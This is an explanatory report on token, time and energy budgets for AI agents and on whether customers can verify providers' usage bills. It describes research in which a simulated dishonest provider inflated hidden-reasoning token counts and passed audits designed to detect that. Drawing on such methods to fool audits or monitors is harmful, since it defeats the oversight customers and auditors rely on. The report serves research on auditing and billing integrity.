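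Agent software does not always help when an agent reaches its limit, so developers have to plan for the halt. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's toolkit for building agents on what happens when an agent exceeds its turn limit: "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

One method, the saga, comes from database design. It divides a long job into short steps and gives each one an action that reverses it. Khan suggests sagas for managing one budget across many servers, and developers can use the same idea for an agent's work. If the budget runs out after the agent has reserved a flight but before it has booked a hotel, ordinary software can cancel the flight without calling the model, so the cancellation uses no tokens.

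Some steps, such as paying a supplier, can't really be reversed. Before starting one, the software can check that the remaining budget covers the whole step, then record the step as soon as it is complete. In the invoice example, the agent would then stop between two invoices, and a later run would begin with the 41st.

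## How do models work when they know their budget is limited?

Software outside the model enforces the session caps described earlier by halting the agent, possibly without warning. A language model works only from the text in its prompt, so it has no count of the tokens, minutes or joules it has used unless the surrounding software adds those figures to the prompt. With them, an agent could in principle plan ahead, for example by writing its report while it still has tokens left. Experiments in 2026 show that agents do this only some of the time.

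### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Task budgets* describes how a customer can give a model an advisory budget of at least 20,000 tokens for a whole task. Anthropic's servers then add to the conversation a running countdown that only the model receives. The countdown covers reasoning, tool requests, tool results and the final text, counting each once.

In Anthropic's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check a program for security problems. It uses 5,000 on reasoning and a first command. The command returns 2,800 tokens, and the agent uses 4,000 more on reasoning and a second command. That command returns 1,200 tokens, and the agent writes a report of 6,000. The countdown ends with 81,000 tokens left, because the history that the software resends with each call does not count again.

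The bill does include that history. The 50-call agent described earlier would use about 50,000 tokens of its task budget, but the provider would count 1,725,000 input tokens. A task budget therefore limits new work, and customers cannot tell the cost from it.

Anthropic calls the budget a "soft hint, not a hard cap" because the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. Two other settings also affect how much a model writes.

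| Setting | What it controls | Span | Enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Length of a response, reasoning included | One request | Yes, by cutting the response off |
| Effort | How thoroughly the model reasons | Each step | No |
| Task budget | Total new text the model works through | The whole task | No |

Anthropic recommends combining a task budget with an output limit to set a hard cap on cost. But an output limit applies to each request separately, so only a session cap limits the whole task.

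A model with far too small a task budget can appear to malfunction. Anthropic warns that it may decline the task, do a much smaller version of it, or stop early with a partial result. It advises customers to measure their typical tasks without a budget and to start with a budget that would cover 99% of them. Customers who track the remaining budget themselves can also make the model stop early if their software subtracts conversation history that is resent, because the remaining budget then falls too fast.

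### A cap set too low

Anthropic's page gives no figures on how much a countdown helps. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, measured the effects of a similar notice and of the size of the cap. They ran OpenAI's Codex agent with an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a small Nvidia machine of the kind an engineering firm might keep on site. The agent worked on simulations of power converters, circuits that change electricity from one voltage or form to another. A separate program tested each result, where possible under conditions the agent had not seen, and the agent's claims of success did not count.

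In the hardest group of tasks, the agent had to build a working simulation from a written specification and an empty template. The software stopped each run at 115,000 output tokens, including reasoning. The instructions stated this limit, but the agent had no count of the tokens it had used. Only 1 of 48 runs passed. In 26 of them, the submitted file was identical to the empty template because the agent had used its whole budget before it wrote anything to the file.

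When Li and colleagues doubled the limit to 230,000 tokens, 32 of 62 runs passed. A larger model running on two linked machines passed 9 of 10 at the higher limit, though it had done no better than the smaller model at the lower limit. Energy per solved task fell by a factor of eight to fourteen, even though a failed run used about 400 kilojoules instead of 167. The smaller model's time per solved task fell from about 70 hours to 5.2.

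The researchers also tested whether the stated limit or the enforced one made the difference. In four runs, they told the agent its limit was 115,000 but let it continue to 230,000, and all four passed. When 115,000 was the enforced limit, 1 of 8 runs on the same two tasks had passed. The larger budget helped even though the agent did not know about it.

Both results follow from the formula given earlier for the cost of a completed task, which works for energy and time as well as money:

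expected cost per success = mean cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose a successful attempt costs $1.00 and a failed one, which runs until the cap stops it, costs $1.50. If a quarter of attempts succeed, the mean attempt costs $1.375 and each success costs $5.50. If half succeed, the mean falls to $1.25 and each success costs $2.50. Under the 115,000-token limit, an attempt used about 167 kilojoules and one in 48 succeeded, so each success should have used about 8,000 kilojoules, or 2.2 kilowatt-hours. Li and colleagues measured 8,357 kilojoules. This calculation assumes that somebody recognises each failure and tries again, so it leaves out the cost of a wrong answer that nobody catches.

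A cap set too low therefore wastes most of the budget, because the run ends before the agent finishes anything. Across 14 groups of runs that included both successes and failures, a failed run used between 0.94 and 2.9 times as much energy as a successful one. A model that uses little energy per run can still use a lot per success. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used a median of 8.6 kilojoules per run on repair tasks, the lowest in the study, but passed only 8 of 111, so each success took 215 kilojoules.

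The point at which a budget becomes too low depends on the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed all 12 of its runs on three of the construction tasks, using between 12% and 49% of the 115,000-token limit. Li and colleagues suggest finding the threshold by trying a few runs at two different budgets. Safety tests need the same caution, because a tight budget would make an agent look less capable than it is.

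### A running count of tokens left

In a further test on two construction tasks, Li and colleagues added the number of tokens used and remaining to every tool result.

| Outcome | Without the count | With the count |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 14 of 24 | 12 of 16 |
| Stopped at the cap | 10 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Stopped at the cap with a passing file already saved | 4 of 24 | 0 of 16 |

The difference in passes could easily be chance (P = 0.33). The clearer change is that far fewer runs reached the cap, but the evidence for this is also thin. An exact test on those counts, ignoring which task each run belonged to, gives a P value of about 0.08.

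Li and colleagues also report that energy per solved task fell by about 40%. Roughly half of that drop comes from the higher pass rate, which may be due to chance. The other half would mean that the average run used about 23% less energy. But the runs with and without the count took place in different batches, and the machine's power draw while generating changed by about 25% between batches. Agents that stop in time use fewer tokens, so a saving is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

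The study also shows why a token budget makes a poor energy budget unless it separates cached input. Over 693 runs, input made up 99% of the tokens that the agent software counted, and the cache supplied 94.9% of that input. The machine processed only 6% of the counted tokens, so an energy estimate proportional to the full count would be about 17 times too high. Running time was a much better guide to energy use. The chip drew a nearly constant 33 to 38 watts while generating, and running time alone predicted the energy of 38 further runs with a median error of 2.4%. These measurements cover only the GPU portion of one small machine that mostly served one agent at a time, so the relationship may not hold on a busy commercial server.

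### Dividing one budget among several problems

An agent with several jobs also has to decide how to divide its budget among them. In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models six problems at once and a single budget for all of them. They made 50 sets each for mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles. Each set had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order. The researchers measured how much each model used without a limit, then allowed it 20% or 80% of that amount.

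In one version of the test, the model wrote a single long answer under an output token limit stated in the prompt. In the other, it worked as an agent with a limited number of tool actions and received a running count of how many it had used and how many remained.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues gave each model every problem on its own, five times at each of several budget levels, and used the results to calculate, with hindsight, the best way to split the shared budget. Across six leading models, three subjects, two versions and two budgets, the hindsight split beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. In the version without tools, the gap averaged 1.16 correct answers out of six. With the 20% budget, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 2.34 mathematics problems per set, against 3.94 for the hindsight split.

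That yardstick is hard to match because no model could know its chances on each problem in advance. The same five runs also determine both the split and its score, so lucky runs probably raise that score. Dividing the budget equally is a more practical yardstick. With the 80% budget and no tools, equal division beat the model's own choices for three or four of the six models (the paper gives both numbers). But for equal division, the researchers counted a problem as solved if any solo attempt had succeeded within a sixth of the budget, whereas the model had only one attempt at each set.

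The order of the problems gives better evidence of poor allocation. In the version without tools, every model at both budgets was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, although the order was unrelated to difficulty. With the 20% budget, models spent between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, when an even share would be about 17%. The longer prompt explains little of the drop in accuracy. In a check on two models, showing all six problems but asking for only one lowered accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

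Agents with tools and a running count came closer to the hindsight split in 27 of 36 comparisons. The count may have helped, but the agents could also run code and see whether an approach was working. Still, GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 never substantially changed strategy in response to new evidence, and the other four models did so in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs.

The mistakes changed with the size of the budget. At 20%, four of the six models missed solvable problems mainly because they had used the budget on other problems. At 80%, the most common mistake for four models was to start a problem, make some progress and give up, although they had solved it when it was the only problem they were given.

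Wang and colleagues then tested a rule on three models at the 20% budget that required the agent to take a first look at every problem before using budget on a second action for any of them. The rule raised programming scores for all three models, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro going from 2.60 correct answers per set to 4.10, but Hy-3's score on abstract puzzles fell from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers' explanation is that compiler errors and test results quickly show whether more work on a program will help, while a brief look at a puzzle reveals little.

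### Time budgets and slow tools

A token count is a poor guide to whether a model will meet a deadline when it spends most of its time waiting for tools. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six sizes of the open model Qwen3 on text adventure games with a time limit, varying an artificial delay after each action. With no delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play, the 8-billion-parameter version beat the 32-billion-parameter one in one of the four games because it ran faster and could make more moves. When each action took about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number of moves, and the largest scored highest in every game. Under a time budget, the best choice of model therefore depends on how fast the tools are.

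The researchers also tested whether models could work faster under a time limit. They timed each model on a question without a limit, then allowed it three-quarters of that time and counted late answers as wrong. The models could call a timer to check the elapsed time. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B finished 30.0% on time. DeepSeek-V3.2 finished only 33.3% on time, even though it checked the timer on every problem.

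Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to meet deadlines, first with examples of answers written within time limits and then with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each answer. Late answers scored nothing, and correct answers scored more if they used most of the time allowed. The share of AIME problems finished on time rose to 46.7% after the examples and 53.3% after the full training.

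Accuracy on those problems rose less, from 26.7% to 33.3%. The percentages fit a set of 30 problems, so the gain was probably two more correct answers. On graduate-level science questions, the on-time share and accuracy each rose by 16 percentage points. The trained model also wrote longer answers when it had more time, while the untrained models' answers barely changed in length. All the models in these tests are older than the current leading ones, which may adapt better.

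### Stopping with most of the budget unspent

Agents can also leave most of a large budget unused. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, a study from Meta, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) told every agent how many model calls it had used and how many remained. One benchmark, ProgramBench, requires an agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In one agent design, a controlling model read the entire history of the run and chose the next step in a single call, then passed the work to sub-agents. With GPT-5.5 and an allowance of 1,200 calls, this agent stopped after using about 18% of them. It scored about 64% whether it was allowed 400 calls or 1,200.

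Dahal and colleagues compared this with an agent that plans in four stages. It reviews what the run has produced, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and assigns the chosen work. The agent does not see the remaining budget while it lists next steps, so that expensive but promising ideas at least get weighed. All the planning calls count towards the same budget.

With GPT-5.5 and 1,200 calls, the planning agent passed 71.5% of the hidden tests on average, compared with 63.7% for the simpler design and 58.0% for Codex. At the largest budgets, it outscored the simpler design with all three models on all four benchmarks. The agents had equal allowances but used different amounts of them. On ProgramBench, the planning agent used 89% to 101% of its calls, depending on the model, and its 7.8-point gain over the simpler design with GPT-5.5 took roughly five times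 as many calls. Calls also vary in length, and the study does not compare the agents at equal token use.

Planning how to use a budget uses up part of it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and only 400 calls, the planning agent scored 56.6% on ProgramBench and the simpler agent scored 62.7%. With 1,200 calls, the planning agent led 67.2% to 65.3%. More calls did not always help. On chess problems in another benchmark, the planning agent did worse than the simpler one, and a first look at the records suggested that extra checking had led it to abandon correct answers.

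## Can customers and auditors trust the meter?

The token counts behind most of the budgets described so far come from the provider, which also bills the customer. Customers can recount visible text only approximately and cannot recount hidden reasoning at all. Khan's reservation software kept agents within their caps, but it limits only the spending that the provider reports. Khan assumes that the provider counts honestly and notes that every other customer-side cost tracker relies on the same assumption. If a provider overstated its counts by 25%, a $10 budget would buy $8 of work, and the agent would stop early with no record of the cause.

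Counts can also be wrong even when the provider is honest. If a customer cancels a response partway, for example, the provider may never send the final usage figures. The audits and experiments described below show that a provider could overbill profitably and that customers would struggle to notice, but none of them confirmed a case of deliberate overbilling.

### The same text, more tokens

The same text can be made from different sequences of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. Competition can strengthen the incentive to overreport. A provider that advertises a price per token 20% below a rival's and reports 25% more tokens earns the same per answer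 as the rival, and it attracts customers who compare list prices.

Providers could publish the probability the model gave each reported token, so that customers could challenge unlikely splits. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in general. But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens and reports the true count if the result looks implausible. With a small Llama model and 600 chatbot prompts, it raised the bill by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from almost its whole vocabulary. Under two stricter settings, the increase fell to 1.8% and 0.28%. These increases came at a setting that makes the model's output more random, as is common in creative writing. The researchers conclude that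 customers would remain vulnerable even if providers published the probabilities.

Artola Velasco and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive by charging per character, since customers can count characters. A provider could keep its average profit margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At one token for every four characters, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. Customers still could not check the charge for hidden reasoning, because they cannot see the text.

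*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps per-token pricing and gives a trusted auditor access to the model. The auditor estimates the average number of tokens the model would use to write each answer, compares it with the reported count, and adds up the evidence from the differences. In tests, the auditor needed about 70 queries to flag a provider that misreported.

### Counting reasoning that nobody sees

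*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. It cites a benchmark run of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Overstating that count by a tenth would have added about $6,700 to the bill.

The auditing system CoIn requires the provider to commit to its reasoning before anyone inspects it. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and uses a model chosen by the auditor to compute a numerical fingerprint of each token. It then combines the fingerprints into a hash tree, whose top entry is a short code that depends on every entry below, and gives the auditor that code. When a customer disputes a bill, the auditor requests a sample of the fingerprints and checks that they lead to the same code. A provider that had made up a token count would have no fingerprints to show. To catch filler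 text, small neural networks also score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

CoIn caught up to 94.7% of inflated bills when the provider added three fake tokens for every genuine one, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider gains little from inflation that small, though a tenth of a large company's bill is a lot of money. An auditor could detect it more reliably by checking more answers. Five checks, each with an independent 40% chance of success, would catch the provider 92% of the time.

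CoIn's relevance check also wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning includes steps that contribute nothing to the answer. To keep these false alarms from accumulating, CoIn samples more blocks before it flags a bill. A provider that it still flags can clear itself only by revealing the reasoning it wanted to keep secret. The system also works only if the provider cooperates and both sides trust the auditor.

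*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) presents PALACE, a system that uses a model to predict the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer, without inspecting the reasoning itself. The auditor flags bills that differ too much from the prediction, but has to allow a wide margin because the same answer can follow short or long reasoning. The provider also supplies the examples used to train the prediction model.

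Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested all three audits by acting as a dishonest provider. Heavily inflated counts passed each one, because the provider controlled the evidence and could check in advance whether it would pass.

| Audit | What the auditor checks | What the provider controls | Highest average inflation that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Fingerprints of the hidden reasoning | The reasoning it submits | 1,469% |
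| PALACE | Reported length against a prediction | The answer and the training examples | 247% |
| Statistical audit | Reported counts for visible text | The reported counts | 51% |

Inflation of 1,469% would raise a $100 charge to $1,569. These are worst cases, since Hoque and colleagues designed each deception around a particular audit, whereas Sun and colleagues tested CoIn against strategies they anticipated. The audits can also improve. When the auditor chose CoIn's scoring model only after the provider had committed to its evidence, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. Hoque and colleagues argue that a reliable audit needs evidence the provider does not control.

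### Receipts and trusted hardware

Signed records can prevent some disputes. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes that the customer sign an authorisation for each request and the provider sign a receipt, so that an auditor can match every charge to a call that took place. The scheme added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and in a test the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted deceptions. But the guarantee holds only if the underlying evidence is genuine, because a signature identifies who issued a count and prevents later changes to it but doesn't show that the count was correct when it was signed.

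Hardware could supply better evidence of token counts. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running, a process called attestation. Hoque and colleagues suggest using one to count tokens and sign a receipt tied to the request. This would make the count reliable for visible text, because the provider could no longer misreport how the text was split into tokens. For hidden reasoning, a provider could still feed the counter text that the model never generated. To rule this out, the provider would have to run the model under attestation too or supply a cryptographic proof of the computation.

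Hoque and colleagues discuss these defences but did not build them. Their cost at commercial scale is unknown, and customers would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and concludes that how ready they are for use depends on whether the model's operator cooperates.

### Real tokens that the customer did not need

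A provider can also count every token correctly but raise the bill by making answers longer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways to do this on four open models, including a hidden instruction to double-check the answer. Each method made the average answer at least ten times as long, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.9 percentage points. A language model rated 97% of the answers lengthened by a hidden instruction as natural, compared with 98.5% of the originals.

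These multiples probably exaggerate the effect on ordinary work. The test used multiple-choice questions and capped answers at 4,096 tokens, so the model with the largest increase, 720-fold, must have normally averaged fewer than six tokens per answer. Chen and colleagues also count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers as inflation, even if the provider made it to improve quality. Some customers would welcome an extra check for errors, but they cannot decide whether it is worth the price if they do not know about it.

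Even a perfect token audit would not detect a provider that lengthens its answers, so Chen and colleagues designed a different test. The customer sends each of 20 questions twice, once as it is and once with a request for a longer answer. The request normally adds a lot of text, but it adds much less if the provider has already lengthened the answer. A question scores one point if the answer grows by no more than 60% and two if it does not grow at all. The test flags a service if the three highest question scores add up to at least three.

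The method raised an alarm 85.1% of the time on average in tests where the provider lengthened anywhere from none to all of its answers. It flagged less than 2% of honest services on average, but the rate reached 7.3% for one model that was only told to be a helpful assistant.

Chen and colleagues then tried the method on 15 outside services that sell access to OpenAI's models, and it flagged seven. They stress that this does not prove any provider lengthened answers deliberately. Six of the seven scored exactly three, the minimum for a flag. All four services offering the older GPT-4o mini scored zero, while the flagged services all offered newer models. The researchers had set the thresholds using other models, and the newer ones may simply respond differently to a request for a longer answer. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service would help show whether that explains the flags.

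### A cheaper model than the one on the bill

Providers can also save money by serving a cheaper model than the one the customer is paying for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that the substitute may be a smaller model or a compressed version of the one the customer chose.

The most detailed evidence concerns resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These services sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven offerings failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official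 service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

The researchers caution that these results do not show what the operators intended, and they do not generalize the results to the other 14 services. The study used the official services as its standard of comparison, so it gives no reason to suspect them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that substitution can result from misconfiguration or cost control as well as from misrepresentation.

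Gateways, which forward customers' requests to several providers, can introduce other errors. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) explains that a gateway may drop part of a long conversation without telling the customer. Chen and colleagues cite the same study as finding billing deviations of up to 62.8%, but these again do not show that the errors were deliberate.

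Partial substitution is harder to detect. If a provider sends a random tenth of requests to a cheaper model, an auditor's 20 test questions have a 12% chance of all reaching the genuine model. With 50 questions, the chance falls to 0.5%, but the auditor still has to recognise the substituted answers. A provider that can identify test questions may also send them all to the genuine model.

Comparing answers to detect model substitution is complicated because honest providers use different settings and standing instructions, which also change a model's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for a few answers that seem unlikely for the advertised model, a sign of occasional substitution, because differences in settings mostly shift all the answers together. Its developers, at TokenRhythm Technologies, report that the test detects low rates of substitution with few queries and controls false alarms.

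Attestation would be more direct, because the hardware could sign a statement identifying the model weights it had loaded. The customer would still need something to compare the statement with, such as a code published by the model's developer.

### Could time or energy check the count?

Customers can roughly check a bill for hidden reasoning tokens by timing the response. If a provider bills 30,000 reasoning tokens for an answer that arrived in 20 seconds, the model would have had to generate 1,500 tokens per second for that one customer. The two-GPU server that Luo and colleagues tested produced about that many for all its chat requests together. Some specialised hardware may be that fast, but the customer would have good reason to question the bill. A slow response doesn't confirm the billed count, because the request may have waited in a queue.

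Energy is harder to check because the provider of a hosted service reads the sensors and decides how to divide a shared machine's energy among customers. In the earlier example, ten requests together used 13,750 joules in ten seconds. If the provider charged the full amount for each request, it would bill for ten times the energy used. Each bill would look reasonable, since 13,750 joules over ten seconds matches the server's real power draw of 1,375 watts. The customers' shares should add up to no more than the measured total, but only the provider sees all of them. An outside auditor would need every bill for that machine and period, and a meter that the provider does not control.

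With such a meter, energy readings could in principle expose false token counts, because invented tokens use no electricity. Artola Velasco and colleagues found that the energy needed to generate an answer rises in proportion to its length. The precision of the check would depend on what else the machine is doing. The measurements described earlier, though made for other purposes, allow a rough estimate of that precision.

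Output counts are easiest to check against energy use when a machine handles one request at a time and the type of request is known. In Luo and colleagues' tests, switching reasoning on barely changed energy per token, and Li and colleagues could predict an agent run's energy from its running time with a median error of 2.4%. An auditor could therefore probably check the output count to within a few per cent, which would catch a provider inventing reasoning tokens on a large scale but not a 1.8% overcharge from splitting words differently. If the auditor did not know the type of work, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, because Luo and colleagues' coding agent used about twice as much energy per output token as their maths problems did.

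On a busy server, power barely changes with the number of tokens. When Luo and colleagues raised the load from 4 to 16 chat requests per second, output rose by 29% and power by only 3.6%. At that ratio, a 1% error in the power reading causes an error of about 8% in the token count estimated from it, and changes in prompt length or caching would add to the error.

The check fails for a single request in a shared batch. The two ways of dividing energy described earlier gave shares for the same request that differed threefold. If the provider allocates energy in proportion to output tokens, the energy figure is based on the same token count that the auditor wants to test. Even a reliable low reading would be ambiguous, because an inflated count, a cheaper model and more efficient batching all reduce energy per billed token.

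## How do organisations ration model use, and with what effect?

A company that buys AI for its staff pays by the provider's count of its usage, whether or not it can check that count, and has to decide how much each employee may spend. In early 2026 many large employers urged staff to use AI tools as much as possible, and by the autumn many had set caps. Press reports document this reversal well, and several studies compare engineers' token use with the code they produce, but the evidence on how caps change employees' work is mostly anecdotal.

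### From leaderboards to caps

In the spring, some executives treated heavy token use as a sign of a good employee, an attitude that became known as tokenmaxxing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). Bloomberg reported in June that the consulting firm Accenture and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had told staff that not adopting AI could harm their careers. Employees at Meta and Amazon could compare their token use on internal leaderboards.

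Under flat subscriptions, customers did not see much of the cost of their model use. GitHub (2026), Microsoft's code-hosting company, announced in the spring that its coding assistant, Copilot, would move to usage-based billing on 1 June. Until then, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub absorbed much of the difference. Subscription prices did not change, but each fee now buys credits of the same value, which the user spends at listed token prices. A business pays $19 a month per user, which would cover the input for about 11 of the 50-call agent tasks priced earlier, at $1.73 each, but not their output.

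Other vendors made the same move. IT Brew's *In 2026, IT pros managed a blur of AI pricing* cites a survey by the investment firm Iconiq in which consumption-based pricing rose from 35% to 42% in the second quarter.

Uber's technology chief said in April that the company had already spent its AI budget for the year. Mint's *Uber's AI bill got so high* reports that this took four months, while Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reports that the money ran out in the first quarter. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried, that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. She pointed out that no manager has planned for a bill of $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers ($4 million a month in total).

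### How well documented the caps are

Uber's cap is the best documented because a company spokesperson confirmed it. Employees may spend up to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, such as Cursor or Anthropic's Claude Code (Lung, 2026, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*). They can follow their spending on a dashboard and ask permission to exceed the cap.

Most of the other reports rely on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported that Walmart had capped use of an in-house AI agent, but gave no figure. Mint's *AI for everyone, but at what cost?* repeats a Bloomberg report from November that Apple had cut the daily allowance of some engineering teams from $300 to $200 and was considering a further cut to $100. Apple did not respond to questions from the trade publication ITPro. Mint also reports that Tesla limits employees to $200 a week and that Meta has introduced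 token budgets while steering staff towards its own AI tools.

The table converts some reported caps into monthly amounts, assuming 21 working days.

| Company | Reported limit per employee | Rough monthly amount | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | $4,200 | Unnamed sources |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | $2,000 | An analyst firm's interviews |
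| Uber | $1,500 a month for each coding tool | $1,500 to $3,000 for one or two tools | Company spokesperson |
| PMG, an advertising agency | $50 a day | $1,050 | Named executive |
| Tesla | $200 a week | $840 | Press |
| Accenture | $29 a month from central funds | $29, plus any project money | Leaked memo, disputed by the company |

In October the news site 404 Media published an internal memo under which Accenture would pay for $29 of Claude use per employee each month. Some staff had been spending as much as $1,000, according to TechRadar's *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude*. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) reports that Accenture told Forbes that reports of a firm limit were incorrect and that the $29 illustrated "one part of the funding approach". The memo fits both accounts because it lets project budgets pay for use above $29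 if someone authorises it, but the $29 would still be a cap in effect for an employee without such a project.

The largest figure in circulation, the roughly $500 million that an unnamed company reportedly spent on Claude in a month after failing to set limits, has the weakest support. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* relays it from a single Axios report, and no company has confirmed it. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing allows a rough check. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) quotes $13.1 billion of metered revenue for the first half of the year, or about $2.2 billion a month. The unnamed company would have accounted for nearly a quarter of metered revenue in an average month, which is possible but surprising.

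### Why the leaderboards failed

Meta's leaderboard, which began as one employee's project, ranked the company's 250 heaviest AI users, some of whom competed for titles such as "Token Legend". Staff reportedly left agents running for hours to use more tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026), which draws on research by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. The leaderboard came down two days after the press reported on it. Bloomberg reported that Amazon closed its own leaderboard because some employees were giving AI pointless work to climb the ranking. In October, Amazon told its engineers that if their work did not benefit from current AI tools, "that is a finding, not a failing", according to ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*.

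Employees can easily game a token ranking because they control the count directly and their employer pays for the tokens. Long agent sessions inflate the count further because each call resends the session's history. The 50-call agent described at the start sends 1,725,000 input tokens in one session, but would send 725,000 if the same calls were split into five sessions of ten. An employee who never starts a fresh session therefore ranks higher than one who makes the same calls in shorter sessions, even if the extra history contributes nothing.

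This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. But token use may have been a poor measure of work from the start.

### Does more token use mean more output?

In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) compared the token use of 404 JetBrains engineers with their commits, the saved changes to the company's code, over five weeks spanning July. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, logs every call its engineers' coding agents make and had set no spending target.

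The researchers compared each engineer's weeks with one another, which removes lasting differences in role and habit. A week with twice the usual tokens had about 10% more commits (uncertainty range 2% to 25%), and a week with twice the usual commits used about 20% more tokens. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (the 90th percentile) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users (the 10th).

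Commits are a rough measure, since a one-line fix counts as much as a new feature. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected for this using the number of lines changed, twice the commits still went with only about 40% more tokens. They also estimated that up to two-fifths of all tokens did not vary with the week's commits. Some of those tokens may have been wasted, though a token count cannot distinguish waste from useful exploration. In a company survey, 89% of technical staff's assessments of the coding agents mentioned uses other than writing code, such as research and planning.

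Engineers chose how much to use the agents, so the 10% figure cannot be used to predict what would happen if a company forced them to use more or less. JetBrains also sells AI coding tools, and some of the recorded use may have been testing.

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) found a larger association at Microsoft, which also sells such a tool. The study followed 16,223 engineers for 43 weeks and estimated that, for the same coding time, an engineer completed 40.5% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging) in the weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it. The two results are closer than they look because the Microsoft study compares the extremes of use, and at JetBrains a tenfold rise in an engineer's weekly tokens was associated with about 35% more commits.

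One company ordered its engineers to double the pull requests they merged. They slightly more than doubled them, but spending on AI rose at least 20-fold, according to Agarwal and colleagues, so the AI cost of each merged request rose nearly tenfold or more. The company met the target partly by checking less of the work by hand. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that the share of merged requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

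Analytics vendors report the same pattern on a larger scale. Agarwal and colleagues cite one vendor whose heaviest users merged nearly three times as many pull requests as the lightest, at about 300 times the cost per pull request. But no outside reviewer has checked these figures, and the vendors disclose only part of their methods.

Huang's rule of thumb has had one theoretical test. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates mixed teams of people and agents and finds that spending the equivalent of half of developers' pay on tokens is generally close to the best choice. The best share is lower when agents are weak or bugs are expensive, and higher when agents are capable and bugs are cheap. Yet the simulated teams that spent the most on agents relative to people had the weakest agents and were cheaper than human-only teams in less than half of the scenarios, so high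 spending can simply mean that the agents are poor value.

### What each way of rationing encourages

An equal cap per person is the easiest to run and sets a maximum bill, but it affects only the heaviest users. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of engineers used 79% of all tokens. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at most 36% of these engineers' use was unrelated to commits, compared with about half for everyone else. If a cap reduced the heavy users' work evenly, at least 64% of the tokens it removed would be ones that rose and fell with output. A high cap avoids this but saves little. Some Apple employees said that few colleagues ever used the full $300 a day.

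The period a cap covers also matters. An engineer at Apple who spends $20 on each of four days and needs $320 on the fifth would hit the $200 daily limit, despite needing only $400 of the week's $1,000 allowance. A monthly cap would let the engineer save unused budget for the busy day. At JetBrains, engineers' rankings by token use were fairly stable over five weeks but shifted a lot between single weeks, which also favours longer periods.

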